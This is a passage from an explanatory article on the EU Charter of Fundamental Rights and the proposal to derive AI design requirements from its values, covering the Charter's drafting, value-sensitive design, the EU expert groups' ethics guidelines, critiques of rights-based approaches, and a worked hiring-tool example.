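# The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights as a design baseline for AI systems, and how designing for rights differs from interpreting them in court

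## The Charter, and the idea of designing for values

The Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union is the EU's list of human rights. The European Parliament, the Council and the Commission proclaimed it in December 2000, and since 1 December 2009 it has been binding law, equal in rank to the EU treaties. Its 54 articles cover rights ranging from freedom from torture to paid annual leave. Courts use it to test EU laws and national laws that implement EU law. *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (Aizenberg and van den Hoven, 2020) proposes using the values behind the Charter as a design baseline for AI systems, meaning that a system's makers derive its requirements from those values and check the result against them.

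### How the Charter came about

The treaties that founded the European Communities in the 1950s had no list of rights. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, filled the gap case by case, and from 1970 it treated fundamental rights as general principles of the Communities' law. In June 1999, the heads of state and government met in Cologne and decided to have the rights written down. According to Gerbet's *The Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union*, they avoided the usual closed negotiation between diplomats and gave the job to a body of 62 people, made up of members of the European and national parliaments and representatives of the governments and the Commission's president. Representatives of the Court of Justice attended as observers. Roman Herzog, a former president of Germany, took the chair in December 1999. The drafters published their working papers and debate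 transcripts online.

Herzog wanted a text that all fifteen member states of the time could accept, and parts of it show the compromise. The Germans understood a right as something a person can enforce in court. The French distinguished a "droit à" (a right to something), which creates no precise obligation, from a "droit de" (a right of doing something), which a court can enforce. The drafters aimed for wording plain enough for the public and precise enough to serve as a source of law, which is probably part of why people can still read the text in two ways.

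Solidarity gave the drafters the most trouble. Southern countries wanted economic and social rights in the Charter, while northern ones preferred to leave such matters to talks between employers and unions. Britain and Ireland tried to keep out the right to strike. According to Gerbet, the drafters settled on "Solidarity" as a heading because they could not agree on "social rights". They kept the articles under it general. For instance, people have a right of access to social security benefits but no right to social security as such, and a right to housing assistance but none to housing. Anyone who designs for solidarity as a Charter value is therefore using a word that negotiators chose partly because it left a dispute open.

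The draft Charter was ready by the end of September 2000, after about nine months of work. Europeana's *Adoption and legal scope of the Charter of Fundamental Rights* records that some governments opposed writing it into the treaties, while others, and the European Parliament, wanted it to be fully binding. At Nice, on 7 December 2000, the leaders postponed the decision and settled for a solemn proclamation. A planned constitution for Europe would have included the Charter, but that project failed. The Charter became binding in 2009 through the Treaty of Lisbon, after a wait that the German Federal Government's *The long road to the Charter of Fundamental Rights* puts at almost ten years. Article 6 of the consolidated Treaty on European Union (European Union, 2016) now gives the Charter "the same legal value as the Treaties".

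### Four values, seven titles

The Charter's articles fall under seven headings, called titles. The first six contain the rights, and the last has rules on how to apply them.

| Title | Articles | Some of the contents |
|---|---|---|
| I. Dignity | 1–5 | human dignity, life, bans on torture and slavery |
| II. Freedoms | 6–19 | private life, personal data, expression, property, asylum |
| III. Equality | 20–26 | non-discrimination, children, the elderly, people with disabilities |
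| IV. Solidarity | 27–38 | collective bargaining, working conditions, social security, health care |
| V. Citizens' rights | 39–46 | voting, good administration, access to documents |
| VI. Justice | 47–50 | effective remedy, fair trial, presumption of innocence |
| VII. General provisions | 51–54 | field of application, permissible limits on rights |

According to the Charter's preamble, the EU is founded on "the indivisible, universal values of human dignity, freedom, equality and solidarity" (European Union, 2016). These values match the Charter's first four titles. The list omits the subjects of two other titles, citizens' rights and justice. The same sentence also names democracy and the rule of law, which are close to those two subjects, but the drafters called them "principles" rather than values.

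This affects anyone who builds on the four values, not only lawyers. Title V includes the right to good administration, which requires an EU body to hear a person before taking a measure against them, to give them access to their file, and to give reasons for its decision. Title VI includes the right to challenge a violation before an independent tribunal. When a computer system refuses someone a benefit, such protections may matter more to them than anything in the first four titles, but a designer who begins with the four values has to find these protections some other way. The AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, draws on a wider range of rights. Recital 48, part of its introductory reasoning, names 17 rights, which *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) matches to 23 articles of the Charter, including those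 on good administration, fair trial and the rights of the defence.

### Two documents that people confuse with it

The European Convention on Human Rights is a separate, older treaty. The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is distinct from the EU, adopted it in 1950, and a court in Strasbourg applies it to those states. The Charter is EU law, and the Court of Justice in Luxembourg has final authority over it. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a resolution of thirty articles that the United Nations General Assembly passed on 10 December 1948. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Universal Declaration of Human Rights* explains that such resolutions do not bind states as treaties do.

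The Declaration has still had great influence. Cançado Trindade, in *Universal Declaration of Human Rights*, credits it with inspiring more than seventy human rights treaties. It is a useful precedent because it shows that a statement of rights can guide conduct for decades without a court to enforce it.

The Charter and the European Convention are closer relatives. Where a right appears in both, Article 52(3) of the Charter fixes its meaning and scope at the level of the Convention, and EU law may add protection but not take any away. The Charter also has rights of its own. FRA's *EU accession to the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), a guide from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, gives data protection as an example: it has a separate article in the Charter, while the Strasbourg court derives it from the Convention's right to private life. (The guide also follows a habit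 of EU lawyers, who write "fundamental rights" for what the Convention calls "human rights".)

The EU is not yet a party to the Convention, although its treaties oblige it to join. Until it does, people cannot bring complaints against it before the Strasbourg court. The Court of Justice rejected a first draft accession agreement in 2014 and will hear arguments on a revised one on 7 and 8 December 2026. Butler (2026), in *Why the Court of Justice Should Say No Again to EU Accession*, urges it to refuse again because the Strasbourg court would gain the power to review foreign policy acts that the Court of Justice cannot.

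### Designing for values

Design for Values is a family of methods for turning moral and social values into requirements for a technology. It rests on the idea that the way engineers build a technology already favours some values over others, so whether it is good or bad doesn't depend only on how people use it. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, uses the car as an example. A lighter car burns less fuel, which serves sustainability, but a low weight leaves less room for airbags and anti-lock brakes, which serve safety. Whoever sets the weight is balancing the two values, perhaps without noticing, and the driver can do little about it afterwards. Since design decisions settle such trade-offs anyway, the argument goes, designers should settle them deliberately and early. They should name the values, translate them into requirements, and test whether the finished product meets them.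 The approach grew out of work on human–computer interaction by Batya Friedman and colleagues, and others have since applied it to energy systems, buildings and AI.

Designers in this tradition consult stakeholders, meaning anyone who uses a system or is affected by it, but stakeholders' wishes cannot fully supply the values the method needs to start from. Delft Design for Values' *What is Design for Values?* distinguishes what stakeholders accept from what is morally acceptable. Its example is racist preferences, which some stakeholders may hold but which have no place in a design. Designers therefore need another standard. Van de Poel mentions codes of conduct and legal rules as possible sources, and a charter of rights is a natural candidate. However, a charter contains no instructions for engineers, and judges normally decide what its words require.

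### What privacy means to a judge and to a design team

Article 7 of the Charter gives everyone the right to respect for private life, and Article 8 the right to the protection of personal data. Judges apply these articles when somebody challenges a law or an act that already exists. Belgium, for example, has passed a series of laws that make telecoms companies keep data about their customers' communications for the authorities. A judge can review such a law without a complete theory of privacy by applying the tests in Article 52(1): whether the limit on the right has a basis in law, leaves the core of the right intact, meets a genuine public aim or protects other people's rights, and is necessary and proportionate.

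Berthélémy and Lund (2026), in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission's mass data retention*, recount that Belgium lost two data retention laws after Court of Justice judgments in 2014 and 2020. The Court's case law leaves room for targeted retention. Belgium's third law, from 2022, targets selected areas of the country, but Berthélémy and Lund, who work for digital rights groups and are not neutral, object that these areas together cover nearly all of it. That law is now before the Court too. Judges therefore treat privacy as a limit on the state, and where the limit falls depends on the competing interest. In *Jautiva*, decided on 3 September 2026, that interest was the public's access to information about companies' shareholders. Allioui (2026), in *The interplay between corporate transparency and personal data protection*, places the case after a 2022 judgment that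 had already cast doubt on opening registers of companies' real owners to everyone, even though such registers are useful against money laundering.

A design team works before anything has been built or anyone has complained. Van de Poel imagines a team designing a health app that can choose among three conceptions of privacy. All three are reasonable, but each leads to a different app. If privacy is secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible, store it anonymously and delete it after a while. If privacy is control, users must be able to decide who sees what and change their minds later, so the app needs an interface for making those choices and a database for recording them. If privacy means that information flows only where people find it appropriate, such as to their doctor but not their employer, the team has to find out what people expect beforehand and build those expectations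 into the app.

A judge does legal interpretation, using a right's text, its limits and past judgments to work out what the right requires, and the answer is binding. A design team does moral interpretation, which starts from the value behind the right, regardless of what the law requires. The team's answer applies to one product in one setting, and the team can revise it later.

Design requirements can also differ from the law in how strict they are. Aizenberg and van den Hoven sketch a case in which stakeholders take privacy to mean informed consent, confidentiality and the ability to erase one's data. The designers implement consent as an opt-in, so the system processes nothing without explicit permission. Article 8 of the Charter is less strict because it also allows processing on "some other legitimate basis laid down by law", so an organisation with such a basis can lawfully do without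 the opt-in. The erasure requirement also goes beyond the wording of Article 8, which mentions access to data and correction but not deletion. However, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already gives people a right to erasure in many situations, so this requirement may be no stricter than existing law.

Designing AI from the Charter raises three questions. The first is why these four values should be the starting point, when politicians from fifteen countries negotiated them in 2000 with no thought of AI systems. The second is how a design team's reading of a right differs from a court's, in procedure and in result, and whose answer should count when they disagree. The third is whether design can go beyond the law, as Aizenberg and van den Hoven hold. This looks easy with the opt-in, because nobody seems to lose by it. The health app is a harder case, because the version that deletes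 the most data protects secrecy best but may leave a doctor without the record that a patient needs.

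## Why the Charter was proposed as a starting point for AI design

Two expert groups that advised the European Commission suggested building AI on the Charter in 2018 and 2019, before Aizenberg and van den Hoven did. Van den Hoven was the first group's rapporteur, the member who prepares its text.

### From advice in Brussels to a design method

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, an independent body, has advised the Commission since 1991, according to TU Delft's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. In March 2018 it issued its *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems*. By then companies, engineering associations and campaign groups were writing their own principles for AI. One well-known list, the 23 Asilomar principles, had hundreds of signatories, mostly scientists, AI researchers and people in industry. The Group called such efforts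 a patchwork and feared "ethics shopping", in which developers move their work to regions with lower ethical standards. It wanted a common framework and based its proposal on the values in the EU treaties and the Charter, which the member states had already accepted.

The Group arrived at nine principles: dignity; autonomy; responsibility; justice, equity and solidarity; democracy; the rule of law and accountability; security, safety and integrity; data protection and privacy; and sustainability. It also went beyond the Charter's text by inferring from dignity that there must be limits on classifying people by algorithm, especially without their knowledge, and on letting them believe that a machine is a human being. Under privacy, it raised two possible new rights that are not in the Charter, one to meaningful human contact and one not to be "profiled, measured, analysed, coached or nudged".

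In an announcement that Wired-Gov carried in March 2018, the Commission then asked a new expert group to draft guidelines "based on the EU's fundamental rights" by the end of the year, building on the Group's statement. This High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* that December. The draft received more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), and the final version appeared on 8 April 2019. The final version defines trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, whereas the draft required only an "ethical purpose" and technical robustness.

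The experts began with five families of rights: dignity; individual freedom; democracy, justice and the rule of law; equality, non-discrimination and solidarity; and citizens' rights. They drew four ethical principles from these rights and turned the principles into seven requirements for AI systems. The table shows the links made in the Guidelines themselves.

| Ethical principle | Related Charter rights | Related requirements |
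|---|---|---|
| Respect for human autonomy | dignity (Article 1), liberty (Article 6) | human agency and oversight |
| Prevention of harm | physical and mental integrity (Article 3) | technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; societal and environmental well-being |
| Fairness | non-discrimination, solidarity and justice (Article 21 onwards) | diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; accountability; societal and environmental well-being |
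| Explicability | effective remedy and fair trial (Article 47) | transparency |

Explicability means that people can find out a system's purpose and, as far as possible, how it reached a decision. Its link to Article 47 adds the Charter's title on justice, which the four values do not cover.

The derivation is loose, though. The four principles closely resemble those of medical ethics, and the December draft was even closer because it also included a principle of doing good. The experts could probably have reached the same list without the Charter. The Charter devotes two articles to privacy, but the Guidelines derive it mainly from the prevention of harm. An engineer who receives only the seven requirements has no particular reason to look up the rights behind them.

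The rights did provide an agreed starting point. The digital rights organisation Access Now, in *Algorithmic accountability*, points out two problems with ethics guidelines: people disagree about ethical standards, and the guidelines are voluntary. Basing the guidelines on human rights helps with the disagreement, but they remain voluntary.

Aizenberg and van den Hoven presented their 2020 proposal as a workable version of what both groups had called for. They skip the intermediate principles and start from the Charter's values, which they connect to technical requirements through a diagram called a values hierarchy. An engineer can then trace a requirement back to the right it serves. Their starting list is shorter than the one in the 2018 statement, which van den Hoven had helped to write. It drops the separate headings for democracy, the rule of law and sustainability.

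### Why most AI principles ignored human rights

Outside Brussels, it was unusual to start from fundamental rights. In *AI governance and human rights* (2023), a report for the London think tank Chatham House, Kate Jones found that many sets of AI principles never mention human rights. Of those that do, only about 15 per cent use them as a framework.

Jones's explanation is partly that AI developers rarely consult human rights specialists, the largest conferences on responsible AI have few papers on human rights, and governments may bring in human rights lawyers only late in the process. She also blames misconceptions, for example that human rights concern only governments, hold back innovation or forbid whole technologies. Against the last of these, she argues that human rights law would allow facial recognition if its users configured and constrained it properly and had good safety or security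 reasons, though many campaigners would disagree.

Jones lists "value sensitive design", the best-known method in the Design for Values family, among the usual labels for AI governance initiatives. The 2020 proposal therefore brought together two fields that had had little to do with each other.

### What a fixed list gives a designer

Aizenberg and van den Hoven propose the Charter mainly because they consider it the most widely shared and institutionalised set of values among the EU's member states. That is plainly true compared with a company's code of ethics, but the European Convention on Human Rights has at least as good a claim, since it binds every member state too. The better argument for choosing the Charter over the Convention is that the Charter has a title on solidarity and a separate article on personal data, and anyone designing AI for hiring or welfare needs both.

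They also explain that they did not use the Universal Declaration because regions interpret human rights differently. A worldwide analysis would have had to stay more abstract to avoid imposing one region's view, and researchers would then have needed to study each region separately. This is a fair point about the audience but a weaker one about the text, since the Charter's wording is often no more concrete than the Declaration's, especially on solidarity. The Charter is easier to work with mostly because it comes with EU legislation, public bodies and a population that lives under the same rules.

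Aizenberg and van den Hoven's remaining reason for starting from the Charter is the "very tangible presence" of the EU as a political and legal union. Their method needs institutions because they want public bodies to oversee the design process and settle disputes that stakeholders cannot resolve. There is some tension in relying on the Charter's standing, much of which comes from the courts and legislators who treat it as law, while leaving aside what courts have decided the rights mean.

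Design theory offers a further reason, which the Charter's proponents do not spell out. In value sensitive design, designers identify whom a technology affects and which values are at stake, but the method is not committed to any ethical theory. Noëmi Manders-Huits, in *What Values in Design?* (2011), objected that it lacks a clear account of what values are, and that designers may infer what people ought to value from what they do value. Naomi Jacobs and Alina Huldtgren developed this criticism in *Why Value Sensitive Design Needs Ethical Commitments* (2018). They argued that without an ethical theory, designers cannot tell genuine moral values from stakeholders' preferences and may end up with an arbitrary or endless list of values.

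Suppose a team is building software to sort job applications. It interviews employers, recruiters and applicants. Some employers ask for "cultural fit", which in practice may mean people like themselves, and some applicants ask for protection against discrimination. With the Charter as its baseline, the team knows before the first interview that it must design for non-discrimination, which Article 21 protects, and that cultural fit has to give way where the two conflict.

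This solves the problem of which values to include, but Jacobs and Huldtgren asked for an ethical theory, and the Charter is not one. It doesn't explain why equality matters, or how much it matters when it conflicts with freedom. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) criticizes this weakness, arguing that regulators' endorsement of "human-centered values" is a pragmatic way of governing, not evidence that anyone can encode such values coherently. The paper draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that some basic values have no common measure, so any official ranking of them is contestable. That seems right, and it is a good reason not to expect a list to settle conflicts between values, though it gives little reason to reject having a list.

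People can also agree on rights while disagreeing about their foundations. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) accepts that the precise basis of human rights is contested, but still holds that they bear on how people design and deploy AI. It avoids relying on a "maximalist" list of rights, and gives the right to paid holiday as an example of how far such lists can stretch. Article 31 of the Charter includes that right, so a designer who adopts the whole Charter takes on more than this argument supports.

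*The Promise and Perils of International Human Rights Law for AI Governance* (Su, 2022) sets out other advantages of human rights law over companies' codes. Human rights law narrows the meaning of contested words. Computer scientists have at least 21 definitions of fairness, while decades of argument among judges and campaigners have left fewer ways to interpret non-discrimination. Human rights law also gives countries a common reference, so companies gain less by moving to where rules are weakest, and it comes with institutions that can investigate abuses and provide redress.

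Little of this applies when designers use the Charter as a set of moral values. The narrower meanings come largely from case law. The Charter is a common reference only within the EU. Someone who thinks a company's design protects dignity poorly can go to court only if the company has also broken a law.

### Too Western, too individualistic, too narrow, too abstract

Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar who had coordinated the High-Level Expert Group's work at the Commission, defended human rights as a basis for AI governance against four common objections in *Beyond a Human Rights-based approach to AI Governance*. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020) recounts the objections and her replies. She was writing about human rights in general, and the Charter is less open to some of the objections and more open to others.

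Smuha responds to the charge that human rights are too Western by arguing that countries from across the world signed up to the Universal Declaration, and that rights can have a claim to be universal even where governments violate them. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *Three challenges for a global AI ethics*, finds such replies insufficient. Drawing on the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong, he argues that Western countries often shape the human rights agenda, and that cultures which put the community first may not regard individual rights as especially important. He would keep human rights as one part of a broader framework that people from different cultures work out together.

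Smuha's reply doesn't help defend the Charter, because only European politicians negotiated it. But the Charter doesn't have to be universal to suit a system used in Europe, and Aizenberg and van den Hoven don't claim that it is. They concede that other societies may well choose other values, that human rights are "not unproblematic or uncontroversial", that the EU itself contains diverse cultures, and that their own analysis has a normative bias. They offer their process as an example for other regions and say they do not want to impose the EU's view on anyone.

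The case for the Charter is strong for a Dutch benefits system. It is weaker for a product that a company builds once and sells everywhere, such as a language model, because whoever chooses the baseline also chooses it for users who had no part in the Charter. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that nations start from different conditions and should be free to choose how they take part in AI governance. Su cites research that found no African or Latin American countries represented among AI ethics guidelines, and hopes that international human rights bodies, which the Charter lacks, can give those regions a voice.

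Leaving every society to its own values also has a drawback, since some governments pass oppressive laws. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) suggests that developers could align AI systems with universal human rights where a country's own law violates them. This supports an international standard more than a European one, but it is a reason to keep some shared standards.

Mei and Sag (2025) object to exporting European standards for a different reason. In *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, they argue that the real purpose of the EU's technology laws is to manage risk and keep its institutions stable, and that the language of rights is "rhetorical cover". They trace this approach to Europe's long effort to prevent conflict between its states. They compare EU and American rules in five fields, including privacy, health care and labour, and conclude that other countries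 have no special reason to copy the EU, though they do not claim that the American approach is better.

If they are right, the Charter's place in EU institutions is a weaker reason to choose it than it seems. However, their evidence concerns regulations such as the AI Act more than the Charter itself. Rights were more than a pretext when Belgium lost two data retention laws after judgments of the Court of Justice. A design team could also take the values seriously even if the legislators had not.

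The Charter is easier to defend against the criticism that rights are too individualistic. Smuha defends human rights in general by arguing that free, healthy and educated individuals are good for society, and that most rights allow limits for the sake of others. The Charter also has a title on solidarity, which includes collective bargaining and environmental protection.

Su is less confident because of how such rights have worked in practice. Court cases tend to focus on harm to individuals and miss the larger system. In the British case of *Bridges*, about police use of facial recognition, the right to private life offered protection against the state, but the case did not address the surveillance economy that makes the technology so common. Su also cites studies showing that lawsuits over social rights in poorer countries have tended to benefit the middle and upper classes.

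Designers may have an advantage over courts because they can consider a system's effects on everyone before it harms anyone. In 2018, the European Group on Ethics gave the example of detailed personal data putting pressure on mutual assistance, such as social insurance and health care. An insurer that knows enough about its customers can charge each one according to individual risk. Every customer may have agreed to share the data, so it is hard to name a victim, but the healthy no longer help to pay for the sick. A team that designs for solidarity would at least have to discuss this effect.

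The objection that human rights are "too narrow" is mainly about whom they bind. They developed as protections against the state, while private companies build most AI. Smuha answers that states increasingly enforce rights between private parties too. Jones adds that under the UN's 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights wherever they operate. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026) also counts AI developers among those with responsibilities, although it notes that formal legal duties still fall mainly on states.

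Article 51 addresses the Charter to the EU's own bodies, and to member states only when they implement EU law. It therefore doesn't generally bind private companies, although the Court of Justice has given some Charter rights horizontal effect, meaning that they apply between private parties. This limit matters less for design, because a company can adopt the Charter as its baseline even where the law doesn't require it to. But a company that adopts the Charter voluntarily can also drop it, and Su expects companies to put commercial interests first when these conflict with human rights.

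Su also worries that companies will treat the process as a formality. The Canadian mining company Nevsun had a human rights policy for its Bisha mine in Eritrea, and in 2015 an outside auditor called the risk of child labour there "remote". In 2020 Canada's Supreme Court allowed Eritrean workers who alleged torture to sue the company in Canadian courts. A company could fill in a diagram of values and requirements just as superficially.

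Coeckelbergh is concerned with another kind of narrowness, an ethics that considers only humans. The Charter does little to address it. Article 37 covers environmental protection, but no article mentions animals.

The most serious objection to the 2020 proposal is that fundamental rights are too abstract. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) observes that these rights are often undetermined and in tension with one another, which makes it very hard for developers to apply them directly. Dignity, which Aizenberg and van den Hoven put at the top of their scheme, is a clear example. Coeckelbergh reports an argument by Rueda and colleagues that people have used dignity both to defend and to oppose care robots for the elderly.

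Smuha sees abstraction as partly a strength, because it lets people apply an old right to a new technology. Broad principles become precise rules through practice over time, and she wants legislators to write more such rules for AI. Jones replies more directly that human rights law is not vague in use. When rights or interests collide, courts can rely on settled tests, such as necessity and proportionality, and decades of earlier judgments.

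The best answer to the objection that rights are too vague relies on case law, so a designer who sets case law aside cannot use it. Writing about the Universal Declaration, an article from United Nations University calls the appeal to human rights a shortcut that does not solve the ethical questions about AI. Aizenberg and van den Hoven would probably agree, since they expect the Charter to provide only the top level of a design. Stakeholders in a particular setting have to supply the precision. Dignity may not settle whether care robots are a good idea in general, but the residents and staff of one care home may be able to say which tasks a machine could take over and which they want a person to do.

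## From the Charter's four values to design requirements

Aizenberg and van den Hoven take the values hierarchy from Ibo van de Poel's *Translating values into design requirements* (2013), a chapter on engineering in general.

### Values, norms and requirements

The hierarchy has values such as privacy at the top. Below them are norms, the properties or capabilities a system should have to support a value. At the bottom are design requirements, which specify what engineers should build. In Aizenberg and van den Hoven's privacy example, the norms are informed consent, confidentiality and erasure, and the opt-in is the requirement for consent. For confidentiality, the designers choose homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them. A payroll service, for instance, could add up salaries it cannot read. Some requirements concern people more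 than software, such as how a company trains its staff to handle erasure requests.

Designers can also work upwards, as Van de Poel explains, by taking an existing feature and asking what it is for. Suppose a CV-sorting program rejects everyone who has been out of work for more than a year. If the only reason is that this shortens the list, the team has found a feature that serves the employer's convenience and may hurt parents and people who have been ill.

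"For the sake of" covers four different relations between a lower item and a higher one:

- The lower item is a means to the higher one, as encryption is to confidentiality.
- It is a goal that contributes to the higher one. A team may aim to halve the data it collects, and reaching that goal helps privacy.
- It enables the higher one without contributing to it directly. A plain explanation of how a company uses data protects nobody's privacy, but people cannot give informed consent without it.
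- It removes an obstacle. If a shop refuses to serve customers who withhold consent, dropping that rule makes free consent possible.

A team should say which relation it has in mind, because each can fail differently. If an encryption method proves weak, engineers can replace it with another means to the same end. Even an accurate explanation enables nothing if nobody reads it.

None of these steps is a deduction, because a person can care about privacy and reject the opt-in without contradicting themselves. In an emergency ward, where patients may be unconscious, informed consent would be a poor norm for privacy, and protecting it would depend mostly on confidentiality. *Translating values into design requirements* requires norms to be both an appropriate and a sufficient response to the value, and people can reasonably disagree about whether they are.

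The diagram is therefore mainly useful for arguing about requirements. Someone who dislikes a requirement can point to the exact step they reject, and the others have to defend that step or change it. But the diagram doesn't show how much research supports each step, which could be six months of interviews or an afternoon's work.

### Three kinds of investigation

A team fills in the hierarchy through three kinds of investigation, which Aizenberg and van den Hoven take from value sensitive design. Conceptual investigations identify the stakeholders and the values at stake, and work out what those values mean. Empirical investigations find out what stakeholders need and how they experience the technology. Technical investigations build solutions and evaluate them. The team can do these in any order and has to repeat them, since a prototype may reveal a conflict that nobody noticed before it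 was built.

In *Value Sensitive Design for Fair Online Recruitment*, He, Deng and colleagues (2025) began with the empirical part. They collected all the posts from 2019 to 2023 on r/jobs, a large online forum for job seekers, and kept the 216,441 that hadn't been deleted. They used text classification to find the posts about fairness, then read these for recurring concerns. Job seekers complained about discrimination (including on grounds that the law doesn't protect), biased interactions, misjudged qualifications and employers' power. In the conceptual part, the researchers connected these complaints to values, and in the technical part they looked for places where existing systems go against those values. One resulting proposal is to mask visual features that may reveal an applicant's group.

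A team that had started from a mathematical definition of fairness would probably have missed much of this. But forum posts can't show how a particular tool affects its users, so Aizenberg and van den Hoven recommend interviews, prototype trials, and "value scenarios", which are invented stories about how people might use or misuse a technology.

### The 2020 tree

Before deriving norms from the Charter, Aizenberg and van den Hoven arrange the values in a tree, with dignity at the root. On the second level are freedom, equality, solidarity and the right to life, which all support dignity. (The Charter lists the right to life under dignity, but they place it separately because it bears directly on safety.) The third level contains privacy, non-discrimination, transparency and safety, which are more familiar from debates about AI. Privacy supports both freedom and equality, and transparency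 supports both freedom and solidarity. Everything below the third level depends on the context, so stakeholders have to help work it out.

They justify putting dignity at the root by quoting the Charter's official explanations, according to which it "constitutes the real basis of fundamental rights". But the preamble lists dignity alongside the other three values and calls all four indivisible, so this is a philosophical choice that the text allows but doesn't require. The choice can affect a design, because a team that values freedom for the sake of dignity will worry more about restrictions that degrade people than about ones that merely annoy them.

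### What each value asks of an AI system

Dignity, in Article 1, is hard to define, so Aizenberg and van den Hoven approach it through its violations, using three categories from a 2015 lecture by the philosopher Moshe Halbertal. Humiliation means making people helpless or insignificant, or taking away their control over how they appear to others. An opaque, biased decision humiliates people because they can't tell what they would have to rebut. Instrumentalisation means treating someone as exchangeable and merely as a means to an end. A company that collects data on millions of people to sell advertising treats them as exchangeable. Rejecting someone's gift means making them superfluous and refusing to acknowledge what they contribute or could contribute. Automation can make a whole community of workers superfluous.

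A team can use these categories to form questions about a prototype, such as whether a rejected applicant has any way to respond. But the categories are very broad. Every employer uses its staff as a means to an end, and the objection is only to treating them *merely* as a means, which engineers cannot measure. Most of the detail therefore has to come from the values below dignity.

For freedom, Aizenberg and van den Hoven cite three articles. They begin with criminal justice because Article 6, on liberty and security, protects people from arbitrary detention. Programs that predict who will reoffend usually rely on correlations, and may label a person high-risk because the police previously arrested people with similar characteristics. The wider problem is *data determinism*, in which institutions judge people by what an algorithm infers they might do or become, rather than by what they have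 done or intend to do. This conflicts with what they call autonomy over self-representation, a person's ability to define who they are and what they aim for. Extending Article 6 to self-representation takes a good deal of moral interpretation, since the article itself is about physical liberty.

The target variable is what an algorithm predicts. If it predicts whether a parcel will arrive on time, anyone can check the result later. But before an algorithm can predict whether someone is a good employee, someone has to define "good" in fixed, numerical terms. Aizenberg and van den Hoven argue that if employees can't contest that definition, they have to behave in ways that fit it.

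There is now experimental evidence that people adapt when they expect an AI to assess them. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants. In one, 513 people imagined applying to a college, and the researchers told them that either an AI or a person would assess them. On a seven-point scale, those expecting an AI rated their approach to tasks as more analytical (6.00 against 5.59) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82). In another study, people expecting an AI also described themselves as more analytical than people who expected no assessment. A pilot with 278 real applications on a freelancing site had similar results, although the researchers could not guarantee random assignment.

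The differences are modest, and most of the studies measured what people said about themselves. But the participants had no information about the AI's criteria. They were adapting to their own belief that AI favors analysis, which may well be false. This slightly changes the argument from 2020, because it means an employer can distort how applicants present themselves without imposing any definition of a good employee, even if it keeps its criteria secret.

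Designing for freedom therefore means telling people when an algorithm is profiling them and giving them reasons they can understand and contest. Aizenberg and van den Hoven want the burden of proof to fall first on the operator, and want systems to leave room for discretion in individual cases. They use Article 8, on personal data, to argue that stakeholders need to agree on which data a task requires. They apply Article 11, on expression and information, to recommendation algorithms, which affect how varied people's news is. They acknowledge that free expression conflicts here with protection from hate speech and disinformation, and leave the conflict for stakeholders to discuss.

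Equality rests mainly on Article 21, which prohibits discrimination. Deleting sex or ethnic origin from the data doesn't prevent discrimination, because other data can serve as proxies. *The Meaning in Hiring* (Van der Ploeg, 2021), a master's thesis from Delft, describes a program that Amazon built in 2014 to pick out the best CVs. By 2015 the team had noticed that it disadvantaged women, partly because it favoured words such as "executed" and "captured", which men used more often. Amazon disbanded the team in 2017. To avoid such results, designers need to examine the target variable, the labels in the training data, the communities the data cover poorly, and the features the algorithm uses.

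Algorithms can also disadvantage groups that no law lists, such as applicants who pause before they answer. Article 21 prohibits discrimination on "any ground such as" those it names, so a design team can read the list as open-ended. But the team can't treat every difference as discrimination, because a hiring tool exists to tell applicants apart. The team needs a defensible account of what the job requires before it can say which differences are unfair.

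For solidarity, Aizenberg and van den Hoven use Article 34, on social security and social assistance, which mentions situations such as maternity, illness, old age and loss of employment. They infer that a system should consider a person's actual circumstances. Statistical systems instead compare the person with the population in the training data, which the philosopher Anton Vedder called de-individualisation. A credit-scoring program may treat a single parent who missed payments during an illness like anyone else who missed them. If a lender then charges that parent more, the parent becomes more likely to miss further payments, which would lower the score again. A human official could take the illness into account. But officials don't sympathise equally with everyone, so giving them more discretion can make treatment less equal.

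Their second inference concerns the pace of automation. They imagine public transport companies deciding how quickly to switch to self-driving vehicles. A fast switch may be profitable but would lead to mass layoffs, while a gradual one would leave time to retrain drivers. They would also ask which parts of a job a machine should take over. A robot may be able to lift a patient out of bed safely, but when a carer does it, the two can also build trust, and patients who trust their carers are more honest about their symptoms.

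Article 34 is an odd basis for this second demand, since it mostly concerns help for people who have already lost their jobs. Article 27 of the Charter, on workers' right to information and consultation, is more relevant and easier to turn into a requirement, because anyone can check whether the company consulted its drivers before it set the date.

### A hiring tool, from value to test

The Delft researchers have developed hiring further than their other cases. TU Delft lists work on job seekers' self-representation as the practical side of the project. Suppose a company receives thousands of applications and wants a tool that interviews applicants by video and scores each one on teamwork.

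The first step is conceptual and comes from the project's later analysis of hiring. A teamwork score of this kind relies on assumptions from psychometrics, the measurement of mental traits. It assumes that each applicant has a stable, true level of teamwork, that differences between occasions are measurement errors, and that a number can represent the result. These assumptions are reasonable for how much weight a warehouse worker can lift but doubtful for teamwork, because someone who seems passive in one team may hold another together. Averaging out this variation loses information about the person.

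According to the analysis, scoring such attributes is scientifically and morally unacceptable if applicants cannot negotiate what their answers mean. Applicants who record a video for an algorithm cannot notice a puzzled face and explain what they meant, as they could in a conversation.

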